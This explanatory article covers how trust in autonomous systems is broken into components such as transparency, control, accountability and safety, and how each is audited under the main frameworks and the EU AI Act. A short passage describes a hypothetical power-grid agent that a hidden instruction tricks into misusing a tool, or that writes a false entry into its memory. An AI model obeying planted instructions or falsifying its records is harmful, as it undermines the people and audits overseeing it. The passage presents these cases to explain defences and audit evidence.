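# Components of Trust in Autonomous Systems and How Each Is Audited

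## What trust in an autonomous system means, and what an audit is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions itself in response to inputs, with varying degrees of human involvement. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots and software agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks such as booking travel or repairing code. People who use these systems, or just share a road with them, depend on decisions they mostly cannot follow as they happen. An audit is one way to find out whether that dependence is justified. An auditor checks evidence about a system, and about the organisation that makes or runs it, against criteria fixed in advance, and reports a finding that others may rely on.

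### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the system and its makers that would justify that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction between an attitude and a property. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction, and also agree that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. For example, a driver may trust a car to keep its lane on a motorway but refuse to let it park.

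Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) describe the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The crew kept trusting the ship's automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, and did not step in as the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators instead rejected automated controllers and so undercut the benefit the machines could have brought, though Lee and See assume that the controllers were good at the job. They borrow the term "misuse" for relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that could do the work.

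Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. Annette Baier held that only trust can be betrayed, and that when something we merely rely on fails, such as an alarm clock that doesn't ring, we are only disappointed. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) takes up the same distinction and asks what the debate about "AI and trust" is then about. For auditing, the thinner sense of trust, a willingness to rely, is enough to start with. The objection also loses some of its force when we consider a machine's makers, because a manufacturer that knew about the clock's fault and hid it would have betrayed its customers.

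### What makes someone, or something, seem trustworthy

The most influential analysis of trust comes from research on workplaces rather than machines. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

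That definition excludes some things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The employee perceives little risk, so he needs little trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people for bringing bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but they will not want to bring the news. An autonomous system can likewise behave consistently while working against the person using it.

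Earlier authors had named anything from one to ten characteristics that make a person seem trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues reduce them to three.

- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. A gifted analyst may have no idea how to talk to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
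- **Integrity** is the impression that the trusted party keeps to principles which the person trusting finds acceptable. Keeping faithfully to a principle of profit at any cost does not count, unless the person trusting happens to share it.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee considering a possible mentor. The mentor may know the profession and the company thoroughly and have a spotless reputation for honesty. The employee might still hesitate to confess a mistake, because a mentor with no particular attachment to the employee may use the confession in whatever way helps the company most. A devoted mentor without ability could also do damage, for instance by telling the wrong people. So the three factors vary independently, each along a scale. They leave open how low one factor can fall before trust fails.

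All three are perceptions, and the model adds a person's general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person. It therefore explains why people trust, but not whether they are right to. An auditor needs to know whether the ability and integrity are really there.

Lee and See apply the analysis to automation. They treat trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, and they give it three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how the automation works, including whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use.

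They match these bases to the older factors: performance to ability, process to integrity, and purpose to benevolence. The last match is the loosest because a navigation system has no goodwill toward anyone, so assessing its benevolence means asking what its designers intended it to do and whether they told the operator. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, cites the stronger claim that the people who design, develop, deploy and use a system matter as much as the system itself in deciding whether it is trustworthy. If that is right, an audit of the machine alone is incomplete.

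People also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator who has watched a controller perform well for a year infers that its workings are sound, and one who understands the workings can estimate how it will perform. Trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, and trust based only on a good record is more fragile than trust that includes an understanding of motives. This matters more as machines take over planning and reasoning. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that observed inputs and outputs, which Lee and See would call performance, are not enough to establish how trustworthy such systems are, and that the knowledge and reasoning behind a decision, which they would call process, also count.

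Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues define it as a "willingness", which is an intention in this chain. Both definitions distinguish trust from use. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, and another may use a system every day because the employer offers no alternative. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust.

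### Calibrated trust

Trust in an autonomous system can be too high as well as too low. The right amount is usually called calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea to work by Muir in 1987. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the area below it is distrust, which leads to disuse.

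Trust can also fail to match capability in subtler ways. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability; where resolution is poor, a large change in what the machine can do barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. For example, a driver-assistance system might hold its lane very well on dry roads and badly in snow. A driver who trusts it moderately in all weather may be about right on average, but trusts it too little on dry roads and too much in snow.

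Efforts to raise trust can therefore do harm. A campaign that reassures nervous passengers about an unsafe vehicle makes their trust less well calibrated. *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles* (Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) favors greater trust in autonomous vehicles but warns against using trust research to manipulate people into buying them. Its reason is related: users should make informed choices about whether and how to use the technology.

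Informed choices require somebody to know how capable the system is, and the user can't easily find out. A passenger sees only a handful of trips, and the manufacturer, which sees millions, has a commercial interest in how the system is judged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. It argues that publishing more information does not solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. It proposes that independent experts see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can use.

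### The parts of an audit

The standard vocabulary for audits comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are the requirements against which the evidence is judged, and may come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy. Evidence is any record, statement of fact or other verifiable information relevant to the criteria. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria, and indicates conformity or nonconformity. The auditee is the organisation being audited, and the audit client is whoever requested the audit, sometimes the auditee itself.

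In an invented example, a warehouse runs 300 robots. The criterion, which everyone has in writing before the visit, is that a robot must halt within half a second after a worker presses its red button. The auditor picks 40 robots, presses their buttons, times the halts and reads the maintenance records. Two robots don't stop in time, so the finding is a nonconformity. The records show that both had missed a service. After considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit, the auditor may conclude that the stop mechanism is sound but the maintenance is inadequate.

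If the auditor had timed the robots first and then chosen a limit of two seconds, every robot tested could have passed, and the result would have meant very little. The sample also matters, because 260 robots went untested. ISO accepts sampling as a normal part of auditing, since time and resources are limited, and notes that the choice of sample is closely related to how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

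The ISO guidelines concern management systems, meaning the policies, processes and responsibilities through which an organisation pursues its objectives. They can be applied to other kinds of audit if the auditors give special thought to the competence required. Using them for timing a robot is a modest extension, but using them for examining the inside of a language model is a much larger one, and they contain little guidance that would help.

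The last part of an audit is the people who rely on the finding. *The five elements*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists three parties to any assurance engagement, the accountants' general term for this kind of work: the practitioner who reaches the conclusion, the party responsible for the information being examined, and the intended users of the report. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. In the warehouse, that could be the workers, an insurer or a customer.

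According to the *2009 Auditing Handbook Glossary* (2009), an audit should raise users' confidence about the outcome of measuring something against criteria. That outcome can be unfavourable, so a report can also give readers a great deal of confidence that the robots do not meet the criteria.

### Kinds of audit, and what is not one

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do it on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when a supermarket chain inspects its robot supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent body, such as a certification firm or public regulator. All three can use the same stopwatch test, but they differ in who chose the test, who may see the result, and how much reason an outsider has to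 believe it. Independence is a matter of degree, and it has failed often enough in other industries to need separate discussion.

A consultant may do the same work as an auditor, such as timing the same robots, but the client decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, and no outsider has to see it. The two overlap somewhat, since audit findings may also point out opportunities for improvement. A fair test is whether the report would still serve its purpose if only the auditee read it. If it would, the work is consulting.

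Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that specified criteria are met. An audit usually comes first and may lead the body to refuse certification. Many audits are not meant to lead to a certificate, for instance when a regulator checks compliance with a statute.

Research evaluation is easy to confuse with auditing, especially in AI, where researchers constantly publish test scores. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power. Assessment covers both, and an audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence to assure others that information is accurate or that a standard is met. A researcher who reports that a driving model brakes correctly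 in 97 percent of simulated emergencies has evaluated it. An auditor can use that figure as evidence, but before reaching a finding must also determine whether 97 percent is enough and whether the model tested in simulation is the one in the car.

### Why auditors take trust apart

Trust is a state of mind, so nobody can inspect it directly, and a survey of trust only gives facts about the people who answered. Trustworthiness is almost as hard to observe, because it concerns how a system and its makers would behave in situations that mostly haven't happened yet. An auditor can inspect a log, a stop button or a crash rate. Each relates to one reason for relying on the system, and someone can set a criterion for it before the inspection.

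Engineers adopted this view some time ago. Hoppe and colleagues describe how the engineering disciplines treat trustworthiness as a set of established technical properties, such as reliability and security, and prefer definitions that can be expressed in measurable parameters. Dividing trust into components also allows different people to assess each one. Someone who can tell whether a robot halts in time can seldom tell whether an injured worker has anyone to claim against, and the two assessments require different documents.

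The division has drawbacks. Hoppe and colleagues observe that engineers often implicitly assume that better technical properties make users trust a system more, and that the size of this effect and how to test it often remain unclear. Lee and See point out that reputation and gossip also influence trust, and inspecting a machine will not reveal either. Brundage and colleagues warn against what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one component in isolation and treats the result as if it settled the risk of the whole system. For example, all 300 robots in the warehouse might stop on time, but their route planner might still send them through the staff canteen.

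## The frameworks that divide trust into components

Organisations divide trust into components for different purposes. A charity may want rules that an auditor can apply, while a government laboratory wants to help companies manage risk and a legislature wants enforceable duties. Their lists of components overlap a good deal, but words such as "transparency" and "control" cover different things in different lists. Few of the lists have legal force.

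### ForHumanity's two lists

ForHumanity is a non-profit whose volunteers write audit rules for AI and autonomous systems. Its executive director, Ryan Carrier, set out eight elements of trust in an essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He looked for cases in which people trust someone or something and asked what those cases have in common.

- Predictability: a belief about how likely the possible outcomes of an interaction are.
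- Transparency: access to information that helps someone decide, especially whether to change course.
- Understanding: enough information and knowledge to feel comfortable with a choice.
- Control: a sense of being in charge, and the belief that there is more than one good option.
- Security: protection from harm, whether physical, mental, spiritual, financial or emotional.
- Fairness: the belief that the pros and cons are balanced for everyone involved.
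- Equity: the belief that others in similar circumstances get comparable treatment.
- Morality: the belief that the trusted party cares about its effect on us, or at least means no harm.

The importance of each component varies with the situation. Trust on a road shared with human drivers depends heavily on predictability, and trust in financial dealings may depend more on fairness than on morality.

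Most of these definitions describe beliefs or feelings. A passenger can feel in charge of a car whose software ignores the brake pedal. Like the three factors of Mayer and colleagues, the eight elements help to explain why people trust, but not to decide whether they should. Carrier applies them to auditing as an institution, first in finance and then in AI, rather than to the inspection of machines. In the essay, predictability means that auditors apply nearly the same criteria every year, and transparency means that the public can read the rules. These may be good reasons to trust an auditor, but they don't include a test that an auditor could apply to a robot.

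ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* describes an audit scheme for any algorithm or autonomous system that affects people in one of five areas: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. ForHumanity sorts its audit rules into the same areas, and the scheme mainly targets publicly traded companies. "Trust" is an odd category in a scheme meant to build trust, and the description of the scheme does not define it further.

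*Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues, 2021) is a letter responding to a 2021 request by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for comments on a framework it was planning. The letter divides trust into ways of building it, including transparency, accountability, disclosure, explainability, control and safety. It refers the reader to Carrier's essay for these, but only transparency and control are among the essay's eight elements.

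The letter isn't consistent with itself either. A list of risks near the beginning puts lack of transparency, disclosure and explainability under ethical risk, and control and safety in a separate category. A few pages later, it puts disclosure under a heading about transparency, and controllability under one about accountability. An auditor who found that a robot's owner could not explain its behaviour might reasonably file the problem under either "ethics" or "trust".

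Still, the six terms are useful for comparing other frameworks, because an auditor can look for evidence of each. For Carrier and colleagues, disclosure includes an organisation's ethical choices, its interpretation of non-binding rules, and its use of data. Controllability covers resilience, robustness and "model obedience". Safety requires enough testing to establish that a system is valid and reliable, and indicators that it stays within its intended scope and purpose. Carrier and colleagues also favour testing finished systems in their surroundings, and cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, as a model. But they place that testing outside the audit criteria, so a robot could meet all the criteria without undergoing it.

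ForHumanity's rules are not binding on their own, but the organisation submits them to governments and regulators, whose approval can give them official standing. For example, it sent a certification scheme for data protection law to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office.

### NIST's seven characteristics

The questions that NIST asked in 2021 distinguished "characteristics" of trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, explainability and safety, from "principles", for which its examples were transparency, fairness and accountability. Version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework dropped the distinction. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is

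- valid and reliable;
- safe, in that it does not endanger people, property or the environment under defined conditions;
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- protective of people's privacy; and
- fair, in that its makers keep harmful bias under control.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics of a trustworthy system. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST pairs accountability with transparency because it holds that accountability for a system requires information about it, and it relates the pair to all the other characteristics.

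NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, even if they don't know they are interacting with it. In NIST's framework, transparency helps people understand what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user.

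Neither control nor disclosure is one of the seven components. The ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system appears under safety, as one of several practical approaches. The passage on privacy uses both words, but there they concern a person's power over information about themselves, not stopping a machine or publishing its crash record.

The framework is voluntary. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. This suits a company managing its own risks, but an auditor cannot use the list until someone has turned "safe" into a requirement such as the warehouse's half-second halt.

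On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, now called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and invited public comment. SI stands for super intelligence.

### Lists from Europe, Singapore and the standards bodies

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Human control is a separate requirement and is listed first. Transparency has three parts: traceability, explainability, and communication, which includes telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

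The guidelines are not binding. In 2020 the group turned them into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist for organisations to assess their own systems. One question is whether the system has a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. ALTAI can help a company find what it has overlooked, but no independent examiner has to check the answers. Used alone, it therefore gives outsiders only the company's own account of its system.

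The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, offers outside assessment through its CertifAIEd programme. Assessors authorised by IEEE evaluate a product, which may carry a certification mark if it meets the criteria. The four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Explainable design falls under transparency, and human oversight under accountability. Safety has no set of its own, so the mark alone gives little information about how often a machine injures people. The programme is voluntary, although IEEE promotes it partly as preparation for regulation.

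Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with accompanying software, in 2022. It covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. The original software ran technical tests only for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the rest, companies completed process checks and gathered documents to support their answers. Accountability probably had to be assessed this way, because running a model cannot show who would compensate an injured worker. AI Verify is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

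ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a survey of trustworthiness in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24028, in 2020. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It treats transparency, explainability and controllability as approaches to establishing trust, and availability, resilience, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy as properties to assess and achieve. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements, and nobody can certify a system against it. Levels of trustworthiness are also outside its scope. Carrier and colleagues wrote in 2021 that none of the ISO and IEC standards that then set requirements for AI were relevant to ForHumanity's certification schemes. The two bodies have since issued a certifiable standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but certification covers how an organisation manages AI, not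 the product.

### A proposal for agents in critical systems

These lists mostly describe the properties of a system as a whole, but a software agent takes many steps, and each can go wrong in its own way. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) proposes a framework for agents that work in power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. Its five dimensions are safety (which includes staying within operating limits), robustness and reliability, transparency and interpretability, accountability and auditability, and privacy and security.

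The names of the five dimensions are fairly conventional, but Al-Refai and colleagues take the less usual step of looking for each dimension at ten stages of an agent's work: perception, reasoning, planning, tool use, communication, memory update, validation, action, monitoring and logging. For each dimension they ask what could fail, what mechanism in the workflow would prevent or catch the failure, and what evidence supports the claim that the mechanism works.

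A hypothetical agent helps balance the load on a power grid. A hidden instruction in a message might trick it into misusing a tool. One mechanism against this is to give the agent permission to read meters but not to open circuit breakers. The results of a penetration test, in which hired attackers try to get past the restriction, would be evidence of whether it works. For accountability, the mechanism might be a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the evidence might be a check that the log is complete. An auditor who examined only the agent's final actions could miss a false entry that the agent had written into its memory a week earlier.

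Al-Refai and colleagues also rated nine classes of agent design on the five dimensions. Transparency scored highest overall, since many designs expose reasoning traces, tool calls or logs. The only class rated "high" for safety separates the model's reasoning from permission to act and enforces limits outside the model. The ratings are qualitative judgements based on published work, so they are more useful for showing where safeguards are missing than as measurements. The framework is an academic proposal without legal weight, but its designers hope it will lead to graded certification like that used in aviation.

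### Where the law stands in late 2026

Unlike the other frameworks, the EU's AI Act is binding on companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law aims to foster trustworthy AI, but its main division is by risk, with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The unacceptable level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and safety components in transport infrastructure or robot-assisted surgery.

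Components of trust appear in the duties for high-risk systems. A provider must manage risks, govern training data, prepare technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) the information they need, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties closely resemble the expert group's list, and an auditor can use most of them as criteria once technical standards have made them specific.

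However, companies did not have to meet these duties in 2026, because the EU amended the Act a few weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the final approval on 29 June and gave the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations not to treat it as a broad pause.

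Eight of the Act's nine bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which the amendment added, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it takes effect in December 2026. The amendment also shortened a grace period for transparency measures on AI-generated content, which now ends on 2 December 2026. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that since August 2026 banks and other companies have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, and that the delay did not change this duty. The Act therefore already requires one form of disclosure, but it will not require human oversight of high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

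Besides delaying the rules, the amendment changes which law applies to robots. According to the Council of the EU, it exempts products covered by the EU's machinery regulation from direct application of the AI Act. The Commission may instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery rules. The 2024 text already treated cars similarly, leaving their requirements to vehicle legislation. An auditor of warehouse robots or driverless taxis will therefore find most of the binding criteria in product safety law, and will use the AI Act mainly for software that makes decisions about people.

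Binding rules in the United States tend to come from sector regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gave bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use advanced AI, including agents. Its sixteen components include human-in-the-loop controls, governance and accountability, testing, documentation and auditability, and reporting and transparency. Neither explainability nor safety has its own heading. The framework is only guidance for examiners, but because examiners supervise banks, a bank has more reason to follow it than a voluntary checklist.

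### The same words with different meanings

The table compares the frameworks on the six terms in ForHumanity's letter. "Listed" means the component appears by name in the framework's main list, alone or paired with a closely related term. "Within" is followed by the item that contains the component, and a dash means the component has no recognisable place in the list.

| Framework | Transparency | Disclosure | Explainability | Accountability | Control | Safety |
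|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity, eight elements | Listed | – | Close to "understanding" | – | Listed, as a feeling | Close to "security" |
| Carrier and colleagues, trust area | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| NIST, version 1.0 | Listed, with accountability | Within transparency | Listed, with interpretability | Listed, with transparency | Within safety | Listed |
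| EU expert group | Listed | Within transparency | Within transparency | Listed | Listed, as human agency and oversight | Listed, with robustness |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Listed | – | Within transparency | Listed | Within accountability | – |
| AI Verify | Listed | Within transparency | Listed | Listed | Listed, as human agency and oversight | Listed |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Listed | – | Listed | A general concern | Listed, as controllability | Listed |
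| Al-Refai and colleagues | Listed, with interpretability | – | Within transparency | Listed, with auditability | Within accountability | Listed |

These frameworks list disclosure as a separate component less often than any other. Most seem to treat publishing information as a means to transparency. Separating the two helps an auditor, though, because a company can publish a long report that contains nothing useful to a pedestrian.

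The frameworks differ more plainly on explainability. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard that sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, defines explainability as the part of transparency that concerns non-experts. NIST pairs transparency with accountability and lists explainability separately.

Suppose a delivery robot stops in the middle of a pedestrian crossing. Its maker provides a complete log, which shows that the robot detected an obstacle at 14:02 and braked, but nobody can tell the pedestrians why it mistook a shadow for an obstacle. The maker has done well on transparency under NIST's division, since the log records what happened, but badly on explainability. The missing explanation is a gap in transparency under IEEE 7001's definitions. Two competent auditors could therefore report opposite results for "transparency" on the same robot without either making a mistake, so anyone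 comparing their reports needs to know which definition each auditor used.

The frameworks differ even more in where they place control. A test of the robot's stop button would count toward safety under NIST's framework, toward accountability under CertifAIEd, and toward a separate requirement under the expert group's guidelines. It might not count toward any component in Carrier's essay, where control means the user's sense of being in charge. The meaning of "security" also varies. Carrier uses it for protection from harm of almost any kind, which is close to what engineers call safety, whereas NIST uses it mainly for protection against attacks and unauthorised access.

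Some of the differences between frameworks are only in which heading a test falls under, and these do little harm if every test gets done. But they can mislead someone who relies on the heading. A buyer who sees that a product has passed "accountability" may assume that human oversight was tested, because CertifAIEd includes it under that heading, but NIST's definition does not.

### Components of different kinds

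A more basic reason the lists don't match is that the six components are different kinds of things. Safety is an outcome, judged by whether people are hurt more often than is acceptable over some period. Control is a capacity, which can exist without being used. If nobody has pressed a stop button for years, an uneventful record doesn't show whether the button works. Accountability is an arrangement among people that sets who must answer for a decision, to whom, and with what consequences. Transparency, disclosure and explainability all concern information.

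Disclosure, transparency and explainability all concern information, but they are distinct. The warehouse's robot supplier practices disclosure when it publishes its accident figures. Transparency requires that the shift supervisor get honest figures about the particular robots she works with, in a form she can use. Explainability requires that, when a robot swerves into a shelf, she can get a reason that is both true and understandable to her.

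Each component calls for different evidence. To judge safety, an auditor needs injury records, hours of operation and tests of dangerous situations, and the result is an estimate with a margin of error. To judge control, the auditor has to have someone try to control the system, preferably a tired night-shift worker rather than the engineer who designed it. To judge accountability, the auditor has to read contracts and job descriptions and perhaps follow an old complaint to see whether anyone dealt with it. To judge information, the auditor has to check that it is true and then test it with the people who are supposed to use it. A score of 80 percent on one component has no obvious relation to 80 percent on another.

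The components also relate to harm in different ways. People usually want safety for its own sake. Control and information are valuable partly because they help to achieve it, and much of accountability takes place after something has gone wrong. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque one is. Al-Refai and colleagues make a similar point about auditability: safety claims are hard to verify without evidence from which to reconstruct events. Information is therefore both a component of trustworthiness and the evidence auditors use to judge the other components.

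Some of the frameworks do group components by kind. NIST's 2021 questions separated characteristics from principles, and ISO/IEC TR 24028 separates ways of establishing trust from properties to achieve. A flat list of seven or eleven items omits these distinctions and may suggest that good documentation can compensate for weak brakes.

### Why fairness, privacy and security are usually audited separately

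Most of these frameworks include fairness, privacy and security, which are not among the six components but are no less important. A driverless car that outsiders can take over, for example, is not trustworthy. For practical reasons, all three usually get audits of their own.

Carrier and colleagues observed in 2021 that regulators had dealt with AI risk mostly where it touched another subject, such as data privacy, employment bias, consumer protection or health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covered privacy, and New York City was preparing a rule on bias audits for hiring tools. Auditors in these areas start with legal duties that apply whether or not a system is autonomous, such as the privacy obligations of a company that keeps job applications on paper.

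The audit methods also differ. A fairness audit compares results across groups of people, so it needs data on who belongs to which group and a decision about which differences matter. A privacy audit follows personal data from collection to deletion. Security auditors look for ways to break in, and have established guides such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. ForHumanity also treats bias, privacy and cybersecurity as audit areas separate from trust, and planned to offer cybersecurity as a standalone audit.

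Separating the components has a drawback, because one failure can involve several of them. If a car's cameras detected children less reliably than adults, a fairness auditor would call it unequal performance and a safety auditor would call it a hazard. An attacker who can send false commands to the warehouse robots defeats the purpose of the stop button, even if the button passed its test. Carrier and colleagues found that organisations which hired outside specialists on ethics or bias rarely combined their findings with those of specialists in other areas. An auditor of control or safety therefore needs to at least read the security report and check that it covers the same version of the software.

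## Transparency and how it is graded

Transparency is the most common principle in published guidelines on AI ethics. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. But the guidelines tend to define transparency too vaguely for an auditor to test. Winfield and colleagues helped write a standard meant to fix this, IEEE 7001-2021, and their paper describes the draft.

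The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information to a stakeholder from the system or its designers. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the recipient. A maker who tells pedestrians that a delivery robot records no video, when it does, does not meet the honesty requirement. A complete maintenance log may be ideal for an engineer but useless to a care home resident. The definition includes designers because some relevant information, such as a team's product testing records, is not in the machine.

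### Five groups and a scale for each

The draft scores a system's transparency separately for each of five groups, because people need different things from it.

- **Users** need to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they can begin to predict it.
- **The public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence that the maker built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. At higher levels they may need source code, details of the training data, and whatever else it takes to repeat the maker's tests.
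- **Accident investigators** need to reconstruct the events before an accident and, ideally, the system's internal decisions.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** draw on what the other groups receive, and also on evidence about the company, such as its quality management.

Each group has a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the highest level achievable. The drafters used thresholds because transparency isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption. Each level describes a property, and the assessor determines only whether that property is demonstrably present, without giving partial credit or grading how well it works.

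The table gives the levels for two of the groups, as Winfield and colleagues abbreviated them for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
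| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

The published standard keeps the same five groups with five levels each, according to IEEE SA's article *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The main change for users is at level 5, which *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. In the same summary, level 1 requires general information on how the system works, including any data it uses. This is broader than the draft's wording for robots, which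 suits a standard that also covers chatbots and diagnostic software. IEEE also includes training data in the scope of the published version.

The levels in the investigator column are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. This isn't true of the user column, where a designer may offer the interactive guide instead of the manual. A user score of "4" alone could therefore describe a robot that answers hypothetical questions but comes with no instructions, so an assessor has to list every level the robot meets.

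The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of 2021 already had or could easily have. They deliberately set the higher levels beyond ordinary practice, and some required techniques that were still being researched. For robots, they put the "why" and "what if" functions in that category.

### Event data recorders

Most of the investigators' scale concerns one device, the event data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a version for robots, a rugged unit that continuously stores sensor inputs, outputs to the motors and relevant internal states, with the date and time of each record. Its capacity is limited, so new records overwrite old ones. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds.

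A thirty-second recording will usually cover the braking before a collision, but not a mistake that a warehouse robot made an hour earlier when it updated its map of the shelves. The draft describes the recorder's functions only in very general terms, so two robots with very different memories could both earn level 2.

Level 3 was difficult to reach in 2021 because robots in general had no standard for data logging, although cars did. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) has since offered a first draft of an open standard for robots that interact with people.

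The step to level 4 probably matters most to an investigator. According to IEEE SA's article, early driverless cars had only simple recorders, whose data showed investigators what went wrong but not why. Recording reasons requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's programming interface normally doesn't provide. Even a good log may not establish liability. Busch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Stores are Liable for Their Robots!?*, consider it unclear whether the recorder in IEEE 7001 would meet the law's requirements for doing so.

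### Assessing a toy bear

Winfield, Booth and colleagues demonstrate the procedure, which they call a System Transparency Assessment, on a fictional teddy bear named RoboTED. The bear converses through an online chatbot, has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, and can shuffle and crawl.

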